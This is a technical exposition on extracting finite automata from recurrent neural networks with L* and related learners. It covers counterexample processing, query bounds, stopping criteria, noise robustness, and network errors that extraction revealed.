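The final table is the same as under Angluin's rule, with the same 19 words. The learner builds three hypotheses instead of two, but it can check for itself whether a new hypothesis still misclassifies 000, so the teacher needs to search only twice.

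Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, warn that implementing the search correctly "can be quite tricky". An error of one position is enough to break it. Stan and colleagues' text starts the suffix one letter earlier than their own definitions require. In the first search, this would give the suffix 000 instead of 00. With the columns ε and 000, the prefixes ε, 0 and 1 all have the same row, so the learner would make no progress.

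Soucha's thesis on learning finite-state machines lists several rules between these two, including one that adds suffixes one by one.

### How many queries each rule needs

Let n be the number of states in the minimal DFA, k the number of letters and m the length of the longest counterexample. At most n − 1 equivalence queries can fail under either rule, so the teacher answers at most n of them.

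If the minimal automaton has n states and each counterexample has length at most m, Angluin's rule uses at most n − 1 counterexamples, each of which adds at most m prefixes to S. Closing the table adds at most n − 1 more words. Counting the empty word, S has at most n + m(n − 1) members. Each member has its own row and a row for each of its k one-letter extensions, and the table has at most n columns.

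With the binary search, S has only n members. Each member except the empty word is also a one-letter extension of another member, so the table needs just kn + 1 rows.

| | All prefixes | One suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members of S | at most n + m(n − 1) | n |
| Membership queries | at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n | at most (kn + 1)n, plus (n − 1)⌈log₂ m⌉ for the searches |
| Order of growth | kmn² | kn² + n log m |
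| n = 26, k = 9, m = 10 | 71,760 | 6,210 |
| n = 26, k = 9, m = 57 | 377,260 | 6,260 |

The last two rows use the size of an automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted from a network trained on three kinds of brackets. Increasing the longest counterexample from 10 to 57 letters multiplies the first bound by more than five and raises the second by less than 1%. Both bounds are worst cases, and many cells repeat the same word, so real runs need fewer queries.

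The bounds count queries, not network steps. A suffix from a 57-letter counterexample can have up to 56 letters, and the learner has to run it from every row. Even with stored hidden states, filling a column for a 56-letter suffix takes 56 steps per row, compared with one step for a one-letter suffix.

### Discrimination trees

With a table, the learner queries every suffix for every row, including suffixes that can't affect the result. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani avoided this in their 1994 textbook by replacing the table with a discrimination tree. Each inner node of the tree holds a suffix, and each leaf holds the access word of a state. To find out which state a prefix leads to, the learner starts at the root. At each inner node, it appends the node's suffix to the prefix, queries the network and follows the "accept" or "reject" branch, until it reaches a leaf.

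For Tomita's fourth grammar, the tree could look like this:

| Suffix to append | If the network rejects | If the network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ε | state 000 | go on to suffix 0 |
| 0 | state 00 | go on to suffix 00 |
| 00 | state 0 | state ε |

The prefix 0001 takes one query, since the network rejects it and the first branch leads straight to a leaf. The prefix 001 takes three. Building the whole automaton requires querying 15 different words, compared with 19 for the table. The table's four extra words are 00000, 000000, 00010 and 000100, and querying them only confirms that nothing after 000 is accepted.

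The saving can be much larger in bigger automata. With 26 states, a well-balanced tree has about five suffixes on each path, while a table can have 26 columns. A badly balanced tree can have 25 suffixes on one path, so the worst case still grows as kn².

However, Kearns and Vazirani's learner needs more hypotheses than L*. A table with two columns can have up to four different rows, so L* may discover a state just by filling in the table. A tree with two suffixes has only three leaves, and every prefix ends at one of them. Only a counterexample can add a leaf, and it adds one at a time, so an automaton with n states takes n hypotheses. On Tomita's fourth grammar, the learner builds four hypotheses, and 000 is a counterexample to each of the first three.

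TTT, which Isberner, Howar and Steffen presented in 2014, also uses a discrimination tree but treats suffixes taken from counterexamples as temporary. It later replaces each one with a shorter suffix, made by putting a single letter in front of a suffix already in the tree. This prevents a long counterexample from slowing down every later query that passes through its node.

Weiss and colleagues suggest using TTT to speed up their extractions. When they extracted from an LSTM trained on n a's followed by n b's, building hypotheses was the slow step toward the end of the run. L* needed 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build the last three, while each search for a counterexample took less than 5 seconds. They did not test TTT, so how much time it would have saved is unknown.

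### L#

L#, which Frits Vaandrager and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores the network's answers in a tree of words instead of a table or discrimination tree. Each node is a prefix, and each branch adds a letter. Two prefixes are "apart" if the tree already contains different answers for the words formed by adding the same suffix to each.

L# keeps a set of prefixes that are all apart from each other, which are its states, and looks at their one-letter extensions:

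- If an extension is apart from every state, it becomes a new state.
- If it is apart from every state but one, the transition leads to the remaining state.
- If several states are still possible, the learner takes a suffix that separates two of them and runs it from the extension. Whatever the network answers, at least one of the two drops out.

When every extension has exactly one possible state left, L# submits a hypothesis.

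L# saves queries by reusing every answer. A table compares two prefixes only on the suffixes in its columns, whereas L# compares them on any suffix for which it already has both answers. This should suit a recurrent acceptor well, because applying the classifier after each letter shows, in a single run, whether the network accepts each prefix of the word. L# can use all these answers, including those for the prefixes of a counterexample.

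The worst-case number of queries is again on the order of kn² + n log m. Long counterexamples remain a problem, and Kruger's thesis, *How to handle long counterexamples*, studies heuristics and lower bounds for L#.

Changing the learner doesn't require a new teacher. Fica and Otop note that their method, which answers some queries by deduction before they reach the teacher, works with a table, TTT or L#. A teacher built on a recurrent network can also be used with any of these learners, since they all use the same two kinds of query.

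### When the equivalence test can be wrong

With an exact teacher, an extra equivalence query requires only one more answer, and every learner produces the same final automaton. An approximate equivalence test changes this in several ways.

The test has to search for each counterexample. For network protocols, Kruger and colleagues call this search the main bottleneck, because it typically takes millions of interactions. A learner that saves a few thousand membership queries but needs twice as many searches could easily be slower. Weiss and colleagues' partition test is so fast that saving membership queries matters more than saving searches, and in their unfinished runs most of the time went into building hypotheses.

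Each wrong hypothesis also gives the test another chance to accept too early. A tree-based learner submits up to 45 wrong hypotheses before reaching 46 states, and the test has to refute every one. L* may skip many of these by finding several states at once. It also helps to reuse each counterexample until the hypothesis classifies it correctly, because this requires no new search.

With random sampling, each successive equivalence query needs a larger sample to maintain the same guarantee. At ε = δ = 0.05, the required sample grows from 199 words at the tenth query to 698 at the 46th.

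In their account of the TAYSIR competition, Muškardin and colleagues favour L* for the same reason, that it needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing. But they chose Kearns and Vazirani's learner for three networks whose behaviour was not regular. They had to stop the learner themselves on these networks, which was easy because it adds one state per round. Limiting the number of rounds also limited each automaton to about the same number of states.

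L* gives much less control over the automaton's size. In Muškardin's run on Tomita's third grammar, one counterexample took the hypothesis from 39 states to 257, so a user who wanted about 100 states would have had no hypothesis near that size. If the network's behavior is irregular enough, L* may not finish the next hypothesis.

If a network probably has a small automaton and the test is weak, L* is the better learner because it has fewer opportunities to stop too early. If the network's language is probably not regular, the tree-based learner is better because it gives a usable automaton whenever the user runs out of time.

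### A counterexample with 57 symbols

Weiss and colleagues ran into this problem with their GRU for three kinds of brackets and three neutral letters. With the partition test, L* had reached the 26-state automaton in 128 seconds. They replaced that test with words of up to 100 symbols, sampled from the GRU's next-symbol probabilities.

The sampler found a counterexample to the initial hypothesis in under a second. The counterexample had 57 symbols, with brackets nested up to four deep in many combinations. L* then processed it for the rest of the 400 seconds without reaching a second equivalence query.

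Under Angluin's rule, the counterexample adds 57 prefixes to S. Each has nine one-letter extensions, so the table gains up to 570 rows. These rows stand for 514 different words, because 56 of the extensions are themselves prefixes of the counterexample. Classifying these words takes about 15,400 network steps from scratch, or 514 with stored hidden states. Each further column adds up to 514 queries. With the binary search, the learner would need at most six queries to find a suffix, and would then add one column to a table that is still small.

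It is unclear which rule the program used. The pseudocode in Weiss and colleagues' 2018 paper, a version of L* adapted from Rajeev Alur and colleagues, adds one suffix per counterexample. The extended paper, which reports this experiment, leaves out the inner workings of L*. The program may have differed from the pseudocode, and the result fits Angluin's rule better. A learner that adds one suffix should normally reach a second hypothesis soon after the search, unless the new column reveals a long series of new states. The 570 rows are therefore only an estimate of what the word would require under Angluin's rule.

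Weiss and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the length of the counterexample. They also give a "possibly more significant" cause, which is that the word may have led L* to many places where the GRU behaves irregularly, forcing it to start building a very large automaton straight away. This is plausible, since 514 words are few for a GRU with 50 hidden values per layer. If some of the rows reveal mistakes, L* has to add states for them, which bring more extensions and columns. The length and the irregularities make each other worse, because a long word gives L* more unusual prefixes to examine.

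They repeated the run with samples of at most 10 symbols. A counterexample of that length adds at most 100 rows, which stand for 91 different words. This time L* produced 23 automata in 400 seconds. The first ten searches took less than a second each, and no search took more than six seconds.

The automata were less clean than those from the partition test. The last one accepts ]]]}, which the GRU rejects. Weiss and colleagues could not tell whether such errors came from missing counterexamples or from the GRU itself, but the misclassified words they checked suggested missing counterexamples.

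The counterexamples support this. The GRU rejects only three of the 23, and all three leave brackets open, such as ab(){c}[(c. None closes a bracket with one of the wrong kind. The partition test had found [} as its third counterexample, so L* learned early on to reject mismatched pairs. A language model rarely generates words with mismatched brackets. Limiting the length made the run faster but didn't make these words more common in the samples.

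### Returning the shortest counterexample

The partition test returns the shortest real counterexample among its candidates, so L* adds fewer rows under Angluin's rule. With the binary search, counterexample length has less effect on the number of queries, but short counterexamples keep the suffixes short.

Short counterexamples also make the sequence of hypotheses easier to follow, as in the run on balanced parentheses that added one level of nesting at a time. Yellin and Weiss (2021) depend on such small steps in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, because they infer a grammar from how each automaton extends the previous one. They recovered the correct grammar for n a's followed by n b's from 18 automata, and for balanced words with four kinds of brackets from 30. A very long counterexample would add many of these steps at once and hide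 the pattern.

The shortest candidate may not be the shortest counterexample that exists. To guarantee finding the shortest counterexample, a test would have to try all shorter words first, and a nine-letter alphabet has more than 3 billion words of ten symbols.

Shortening a counterexample after finding it takes less computation. The learner deletes one symbol at a time and keeps the deletion if the network and the hypothesis still disagree. For example, the random sampler found tg(gu()uh) for the LSTM trained on balanced parentheses. If the network classifies the shortened words correctly, one pass over the ten symbols removes all six letters and leaves (()), the word that the partition test found for the same network. This pass requires at most ten runs of the network.

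The method works less well on the 57-symbol word. It could remove the 19 neutral letters, but deleting any one of the 38 brackets leaves another unmatched. The network and the hypothesis would then probably both reject the word. A better version would delete matching pairs together, but that requires some prior knowledge of the language. Limiting the length of the samples requires no such knowledge, but the test then can't find errors that occur only in longer words.

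## When the procedure stops and when it does not

A run of L* on a network can end in three ways. The equivalence test may accept a hypothesis that agrees with the network on every word, it may accept one that doesn't, or the run may reach a limit on time, memory or states before the test accepts anything. The first two look the same to the user. A coarse partition can lead to false acceptance in under a second, so a run that stops on its own doesn't show that the network's language is regular, let alone that the automaton is right.

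If the run reaches a limit, the program normally returns its latest hypothesis. If the equivalence test was still searching at that point, it had not yet found a mistake in the hypothesis. If L* was updating its table, it was responding to a counterexample, so the returned automaton misclassifies at least one known word. Weiss and colleagues found that extractions from badly trained networks often ran out of time while L* was updating its table. They had already limited time or size in their 2018 experiments, and mention that some networks could otherwise lead to automata with more than 30,000 states.

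### Languages that no DFA fits

If a language is not regular, its prefixes fall into infinitely many Myhill–Nerode classes. A hypothesis has finitely many states, so it must put two prefixes from different classes into the same state, and adding some suffix to both produces a string that it misclassifies. An exact teacher would therefore reject every hypothesis, and the procedure would never stop. Each hypothesis would have more states than the last, with no minimal DFA to set an upper limit. An approximate test may still accept one of these incorrect hypotheses.

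Take the language of n a's followed by n b's. A DFA that is right for n up to N and rejects everything else needs:

- N + 1 states to count the a's, from none to N
- N states for the b's still to come once the first b has arrived, from N − 1 down to none
- one state that permanently rejects

That makes 2N + 2 states, which is 4 for N = 1, 6 for N = 2 and 42 for N = 20. Each of these automata misclassifies the word with N + 1 a's and N + 1 b's, and correcting this takes two more states.

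Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on this language as a language model, using 5,000 words with an average length of 50. They then ran L* on it for 400 seconds and obtained correct approximations up to n = 20. L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build the last three hypotheses and had spent 53 seconds on the next one when time ran out, which together made up more than half of the run. If each further level took nine seconds longer than the one before, reaching n = 30 would take another 19 minutes.

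The training words had 25 a's on average, so n = 20 is well within the range the LSTM had seen. The run ended because of the time limit and does not show how far the LSTM can count.

### The finite-precision objection

On a real computer, each hidden value takes up a fixed number of bits, so the network has only finitely many hidden states. These can serve as the states of a DFA, so the network's language must be regular, and L* with an exact teacher must stop.

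The objection is correct, but the bound it gives is far too large to be useful. The LSTM above has two layers of hidden size 50, so its state is 200 numbers. With 32 bits per number, there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁹²⁶. L* already took about a minute per hypothesis at around 40 states.

The minimal DFA may be much smaller than this and still be far too large to extract. Suppose an LSTM counts by adding 1 to a memory value for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 has no effect once the value reaches 2²⁴, which is about 16.8 million. The counter then fails, which makes the language regular. But a DFA that counts this far needs more than 33 million states. L* would propose correct approximations for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no practical run could distinguish this network from one that counts forever.

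How far a network can count also depends on its architecture. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) cites a proof that finite-precision GRUs are equivalent to DFAs, and a result that finite-precision LSTMs can simulate machines with counters while GRUs can't. But a counter with a fixed number of bits has a maximum value, so the practical difference is that an LSTM can count much further before it fails.

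### Networks that learned their target badly

A run can also fail to finish when the target is a small regular language that the network has learned badly. Weiss and colleagues studied this case in the 2022 extended version of their paper. They generated ten random DFAs with ten states and ten letters each, and for each DFA they trained two LSTMs and two GRUs, with hidden sizes of 50 and 100. The training routine was too weak for these targets, and the 40 networks classified only 74% to 79% of their test words correctly on average. Weiss and colleagues then ran L* from scratch on each network five times, with time limits of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 seconds, making 200 extractions in total.

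The table compares the shortest and longest runs. Each figure is an average over ten networks. Agreement measures how often the extracted automaton matches its network on random words of length 1,000.

| Network | Test accuracy | States, 50 s | States, 1,000 s | Agreement, 50 s | Agreement, 1,000 s | Agreement of last partition, 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size 50 | 74% | 116 | 810 | 85% | 90% | 66% |
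| LSTM, size 100 | 78% | 113 | 728 | 77% | 82% | 62% |
| GRU, size 50 | 75% | 132 | 830 | 86% | 89% | 70% |
| GRU, size 100 | 79% | 141 | 780 | 76% | 81% | 62% |

Giving the extraction twenty times as long to run made the automata about six times as large but raised their agreement with the networks by only three to five percentage points. The larger networks had learned their targets slightly better, but the automata matched them less well. So a network's accuracy on its task is a poor predictor of how easily a DFA can approximate it.

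The extra time produced few new hypotheses. The 50-second runs used five or six counterexamples on average, and the 1,000-second runs only about three more. The time went into table updates, while equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average. At least one update took more than 10 seconds in every 50-second run and more than 314 seconds in every 1,000-second run. Each new hypothesis took longer to build than the last, so doubling the time limit usually added less than one counterexample.

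The last column shows the results when the program returns the automaton defined by the partition instead of the last L* hypothesis. This automaton was less accurate in every setting, and more time didn't help, because the partition hardly changed. For the LSTMs of hidden size 50, the partition had 1,029 regions on average after 50 seconds and 1,032 after 1,000. The resulting automaton, once minimized, grew from 157 states to 162, while the L* hypothesis grew from 116 to 810.

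The partition changes so little partly because the test splits a region only if it can't find a counterexample. The hypothesis is probably accurate because L* checks its states on many suffixes, but these checks also make it slower to build. Exploring a partition takes time proportional to the number of regions, while the time L* takes grows as a higher power of the number of states.

### Telling the causes apart

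A run may fail to finish because the network counts or tracks nesting, or because it has learned a simple rule badly. A less harmful possibility is that the language is regular but needs more states than L* can find in the time allowed. Wickramasinghe and colleagues had such a case with the language of words whose fifth letter from the end is 1. The target needs 32 states, and L* had reached 28 when the ten-second limit stopped it.

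The counterexamples are the first thing to look at. If the network counts or tracks nesting, they tend to form a series, such as (()), ((())) and (((()))), and each adds the same small number of states to the hypothesis. For balanced parentheses, this is one state per extra level of nesting. If the network has learned its rule badly, the counterexamples have no obvious pattern and the hypotheses grow in jumps.

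The email network is an example of the second kind. A DFA for the intended address format needs 13 states. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training words was close to chance. The test found a counterexample within five seconds, and L* was still working on the resulting update when the 400 seconds ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

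L* can encounter irregular behavior in a network even when the counterexamples follow a regular pattern, because it also queries many other words while it updates its table. For example, with the GRU trained on three kinds of brackets, the first 24 hypotheses reflected new ways of nesting brackets, and L* built each in less than ten seconds. The next counterexample, [([])], is correctly nested and fits the pattern, but the update took 68 seconds and the hypothesis grew from 26 states to 47. Later updates took 15 to 35 seconds each. A badly nested word that the GRU accepts, (([[])]], appeared among the counterexamples only near the end of the run.

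The 47-state automaton also showed where the GRU went wrong. The letters a, b and c are neutral in this language, so reading one should never change the state, but in this automaton some of them did. Anyone who knows the target language can easily check for this.

If the counterexamples form a series, the user can test the pattern directly instead of waiting for L* to reach it. Suppose the hypotheses for n a's followed by n b's have reached n = 10. The user can run the network on 50 a's followed by 49, 50 or 51 b's. If it accepts only the word with 50 b's, it almost certainly counts at least that far, and extending the DFA one level at a time wastes effort. If it gets these words wrong, its counting fails somewhere between 10 and 50, and a few more words will show roughly where.

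A network that handles nested structure needs a different kind of model. The tree-based learner of da Silva and Yovine can represent unlimited nesting with a few rules, and it is guaranteed to stop if some tree automaton describes exactly the words that the network accepts. This condition is weaker than regularity, but a trained network can still fail to meet it.

### Learning from randomly flipped answers

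Weiss and colleagues describe L* as intolerant of noise. When a badly trained network makes a few mistakes, L* starts building very large automata that reproduce them. They suggest looking for ways to recognize and overcome this noise, which raises the question of whether L* could recover a simple rule that a network mostly follows.

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied an artificial version of this problem. They generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states and reversed the answer for each word with a small probability p. The learner always got the same answer for the same word, as it would from a network. They then ran Kearns and Vazirani's tree-based learner for at most 250 rounds, using a random-sampling test with ε and δ set to 0.005 and words averaging 99 letters.

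Success meant that the extracted DFA was closer to the original DFA than the noisy answers were. The table gives averages over 50 original DFAs.

| Answers reversed | Words on which the extracted DFA differs from the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The learner removes most of the noise when fewer than about 0.25% of answers are reversed. Past that sharp threshold it makes the errors much worse, and with 1% of answers reversed, the extracted DFA is wrong on more than 12% of words. Ye and colleagues found a similar threshold when they changed letters of the word at random instead of reversing the answer.

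Even very little noise prevents the run from stopping. For a 40-state target, the sampling test draws about 6,600 words at around the 40th round. If 0.1% of answers are reversed, about seven of those words will have the wrong answer, so the test almost always rejects even a correct DFA. In the experiments, runs usually continued to the limit of 250 rounds, and the final automata had about twice as many states as the originals on average. Stopping there lost little, since the distance to the original DFA had mostly settled by then.

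When the errors had a structure, however, the learner approximated them instead of removing them. Ye and colleagues gave each letter a whole-number weight and used a counter to add up the weights in each word. The noisy system accepted every word whose total was zero or less, as well as every word the original DFA accepted. At every noise level they tried, the extracted DFA was further from the original than the noisy system was. Even when the noise affected only 0.025% of words on average, the extracted DFA differed from the original on 0.035% and from the noisy system on 0.021%.

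### Whether network errors resemble random noise

Ye and colleagues left recurrent networks to future work, so there is no direct answer. Several things suggest that network errors are closer to the counter than to random reversals.

When answers are reversed at random, mistakes on different words are independent. A network, however, processes words through shared hidden states, so if it misclassifies a word because of the hidden state that some prefix leads to, it will probably misclassify other words that lead to similar states. Consistent with this, Muškardin's experiments found further counterexamples much more easily after the first misclassified word. Some LSTMs can also count, and counting is the kind of structure that the learner failed to remove.

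Ye and colleagues also prove that random reversals almost surely produce a language that no program can list word by word. A network is a program that classifies every word, so its language can't be random in this strict sense. In practice, though, its errors can follow from a rule and still look random to a learner that encounters only a few thousand of them.

The amount of error also matters. The 40 badly trained networks were wrong on 21% to 26% of their test words, about a hundred times the threshold. Even if those errors had been completely random, the learner could not have recovered the original DFAs. Recovery seems more plausible for a network that makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand words, if the mistakes are scattered. Extracting automata from such networks and comparing them with the known targets would test this. The results may also depend on the learner, because Ye and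 colleagues did not run Angluin's original version of L*.

Removing noise helps a user who wants the simple rule behind a network's behavior. It doesn't help a user who is looking for the network's mistakes, because the extracted automaton should then misclassify the same words as the network.

### How hard an exact answer would be

A better equivalence test could prevent false acceptance, though it would not help with languages that have no small DFA. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent language models are equivalent. The networks it studies give each word a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it.

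Marzouk and de la Higuera extended this to comparisons between a network and an automaton. Their networks are language models with one hidden layer, which use the ReLU function (it replaces negative numbers with zero) and have rational weights of unlimited precision. Deciding whether such a network gives every word the same probability as a given deterministic probabilistic automaton is impossible in general. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs:

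1. Take an automaton with one state and one letter, a. At each step it produces another a with probability ½ and ends the word with probability ½.
2. Build a network that simulates one step of the program for each letter it reads. While the program is still running, the network also predicts ½ for each option. If the program stops, the prediction changes.
3. The network and the automaton then agree on all words exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that could test their equivalence would solve the halting problem.

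No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. Comparing them only on words up to a given length is decidable but can still take exponential time.

These results depend on unlimited precision, because the network stores the program's memory in the digits of a hidden value. A network on real hardware has finitely many states, so one could in principle compare it with an automaton by checking every state, but with 10¹⁹²⁶ states this is impractical.

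Marzouk and de la Higuera show that if the user accepts a tolerance c and the network's word probabilities add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any word's probability differs between the two models by more than c. The algorithm checks words until those it has checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both models. No remaining word can then have a probability above c under either model, so none can differ by more than c. The algorithm may have to check an extremely large number of words.

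They also prove that finding such a difference among words up to a given length is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. The result also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with only two bits per value. But the difficulty in the proof comes entirely from the automaton, which is nondeterministic and encodes a logical formula. The network gives all words of the same length the same probability. Because L* produces deterministic automata, the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

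Deciding whether a network and a DFA are equivalent is also hard, by a simple argument. One can build a network that reads a list of true and false values and accepts it if they satisfy a given logical formula. Checking whether this network is equivalent to the DFA that rejects everything amounts to checking that no values satisfy the formula, which is hard. Like most such results, this one concerns networks built to be difficult, and trained networks may be easier.

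L* needs an acceptor, and a language model can serve as one if a probability threshold determines which words it accepts. In 2020, Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether an algorithm can decide if such a model accepts the same words as a given DFA, and whether one can decide if the set of accepted words is regular. They also left open whether the undecidability results hold for activation functions such as tanh, which most recurrent networks use.

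### Choosing when to stop

Since nobody can rely on an exact test, a run needs stopping rules. A reasonable standard is that the user can still make a true statement about the automaton whenever a rule ends the run. A plain time limit meets this standard if the user calls the run unfinished. The limits used by Wickramasinghe and colleagues are riskier because their program accepts the current hypothesis after ten seconds, so a timeout looks like an ordinary acceptance. Their accuracy figures are still valid because they come from a separate comparison.

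It makes sense to set limits on time, states and word length before the run starts. The time limit has to apply during table updates too, or a single update may take most of the run. The program should also save every hypothesis, with the time and the word that refuted it. Then the earlier hypotheses are still available if the run stops during an update, and the user can look for patterns in the counterexamples afterwards.

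Two signs are good reasons to stop before the limit. The first is a pattern in the counterexamples that a direct check on much longer words confirms. The second is that the hypotheses keep growing while their agreement with the network on a fixed set of words has stopped improving. The second sign can mislead if most of those words are easy. For example, agreement on a sample of uniformly random words would hardly improve as L* learned deeper levels of nesting.

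An earlier hypothesis is sometimes better to keep than the last one. Ye and colleagues saved a hypothesis every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that was almost the same as the last. The number of words on which the two differed could be at most a thousandth of the number the last one accepted. When at most 0.25% of answers were reversed, this removed between 28% and 37% of the states and hardly affected the accuracy. With 1% reversed, it removed almost none. Looser limits gave smaller but considerably less accurate automata.

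After choosing an automaton, the user should measure its agreement with the network on new words, because the automaton will look better than it is on words that influenced the choice. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent random words are enough to estimate the agreement to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The estimate holds only for the distribution the words came from.

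Anyone who publishes an automaton from an unfinished run should state:

- which limit ended the run, and whether L* was updating its table or the test was searching
- the number of hypotheses, their sizes and the time each update took
- the shortest known word on which the automaton and the network disagree
- the agreement with the network on new words, how those words were chosen, and how well a constant answer would have done on them
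- whether the counterexamples followed a pattern, and the result of any direct check

For the run on n a's and n b's, this would mean reporting that the 400-second limit interrupted a table update, that the last automaton was right up to n = 20, and that a counterexample had already shown that it differed from the network. A reader who saw only the automaton might conclude that the LSTM stops counting at 20.

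## Errors found in networks that had passed their tests

A counterexample shows only that the hypothesis and the network disagree about a word, so finding the network's errors also requires checking the word against the target language. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that an extracted automaton may differ from the target either because the network learned the wrong language or because the automaton does not match the network.

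Three words from experiments by Weiss and colleagues illustrate the combinations. The first two come from the email network and the third from the network trained on three kinds of brackets.

| Word | Automaton | Network | Target language | Which is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @@y.net | accepts | rejects | rejects | the automaton |
| 25.net | rejects | accepts | rejects | the network |
| [([a]]) | accepts | accepts | rejects | both |

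Only the first two words are counterexamples. The automaton and the network agree on the third, so an equivalence test can't return it. One finds such a word by comparing the automaton with the target.

This check is easy to forget. Muškardin writes that the counterexamples found for balanced parentheses are often errors of the network, but almost all of the words listed in the thesis are balanced. The network probably accepts the balanced words, in which case it is right about them and only the automaton was wrong.

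### Email addresses

The LSTM for email addresses had perfect scores on its 40,000 training words, half of them valid, and on its 2,000 test words. Even so, three of the seven counterexamples that Weiss and colleagues found with the partition test are words that the network wrongly accepts:

- 25.net, after 1.6 seconds of searching
- 5x.nem, after 2.3 seconds
- 2hs.net, after 3.6 seconds

The network correctly rejects the other four, which are @@y.net, 0ch.nom, 9s.not and @cp.net.

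None of the three accepted words contains an @, and 5x.nem also has a wrong ending. The rule the network follows instead is unclear, since it accepts 5x.nem but rejects 0ch.nom and 9s.not, which also start with a digit, lack an @ and have a wrong ending.

The published definition of the target language requires an address to start with a letter, but the shortest valid word in the training set was 0@m.com. The program that generated the training words evidently followed a looser definition. This doesn't affect the three errors, because both definitions require an @. It would matter for a word like 7ann@site.net, where the network could appear wrong for accepting the word as it was trained to do.

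### Counting digits and reading lists

An appendix to the 2018 paper describes two more networks with perfect scores. Weiss and colleagues trained each on 20,000 words and tested it on 2,000, with equal numbers of valid and invalid words.

The first, an LSTM, learned a counting language. A valid word contains the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere, and each digit may repeat until the next one appears. A DFA for this language needs seven states, and L* proposed the correct one after 9.5 seconds. Since that DFA was correct, any later counterexample had to be a word the LSTM misclassified. The equivalence test found one after another 85 seconds. The LSTM accepts aca11, although it has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

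The next 12 counterexamples took less than six seconds each. The LSTM wrongly accepts four of them (blw11, drxr11, elrs11 and pgl11) and correctly rejects the other eight, including dnm11 and bzm11. When the 400 seconds ran out, the automaton had 118 states.

That automaton agreed with the LSTM on every training word, and the LSTM had classified every training word correctly. So the seven-state DFA and the 118-state automaton both fit all 20,000 examples, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either one.

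The second network, a GRU, learned to recognize simple lists of comma-separated items in square brackets. It wrongly accepted a string that contained only an opening bracket and a comma. Most of the 14 counterexamples in this run were words the network had misclassified. An automaton for the target language needs six states, and the last one extracted had 441.

### Parentheses and brackets

The GRU for balanced parentheses classified all 44,697 of its training words correctly, of which 25,243 were balanced. The first eight counterexamples led L* to increasingly deep nesting, and the GRU classified them all correctly. The ninth, which took 10.7 seconds to find, was an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted. It has a long run of opening parentheses, the letter v, an empty pair, and the wrong number of closing parentheses.

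The training set included words nested up to 11 deep, so the GRU had seen nesting at least as deep as this word's. Weiss and colleagues think the GRU had overfitted to peculiarities of the deeply nested examples. They found no misclassified word for the LSTM trained on the same language, but that extraction timed out during a table update.

The GRU for three kinds of brackets is a language model, so it had no accuracy score. Weiss and colleagues report a cross-entropy loss of about 1.7 on the training, validation and test sets. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next symbol. The loss can't reach zero for this language, since several continuations are correct at every point.

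If a network moves 1% of its probability from the correct symbols to a wrong bracket, a loss like this rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, at that point. But 1% is enough for the acceptor to accept the wrong bracket, because Weiss and colleagues set the threshold at t = 0.01.

Weiss and colleagues found the error in the automaton that followed the 24th hypothesis, in which some neutral letters lead from one state to another. They ran [([a]]), one of the shortest words leading to a new accepting state, on the GRU, which accepted it.

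### Why the test scores missed them

If a network misclassifies a fraction p of the words in the test distribution, its chance of making no mistake on 2,000 independent test words is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that level. All the email errors are invalid words that the network accepts. Only 1,000 of the test words were invalid, so the bound on the error rate for invalid words is about 0.3%.

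Both bounds apply only to words drawn from the test distribution. Weiss and colleagues made the invalid words in two ways, and neither was likely to produce a word like 25.net:

- Some were random strings. Of all six-symbol strings over this alphabet, only about one in 2.3 million consists of two letters or digits followed by .net.
- Others were valid addresses with up to nine characters added, removed, changed or moved. According to the description of the generator, most valid addresses had between 9 and 23 characters. To get 25.net from 25@ab.net, the program would have to delete exactly the three characters @, a and b.

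The training and test sets came from the same generator, so both lacked the same kinds of words. A network can make errors on those words that the test set won't reveal.

A second check required the networks to reach at least 99.9% accuracy on up to 1,000 uniformly random words of each of the lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. This check skipped lengths 5 and 6, the lengths of seven of the eight misclassified words listed above for the email and counting networks. Including those lengths would probably not have helped much. A thousand random five-symbol words over the counting alphabet include, on average, only 0.6 words made of three letters followed by 11, and the LSTM correctly rejects many of those.

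A much larger test set doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Weiss and colleagues cite Gorman and Sproat (2016), who trained an LSTM-based network on 22 million examples to convert numbers into words. It made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million examples but made occasional errors on a separate test set of 240,000. If both sets had come from the same distribution, a network with a perfect score on the first would be expected to make fewer than one error on the second. Perhaps the two sets differed, or the researchers used the development set to choose the network.

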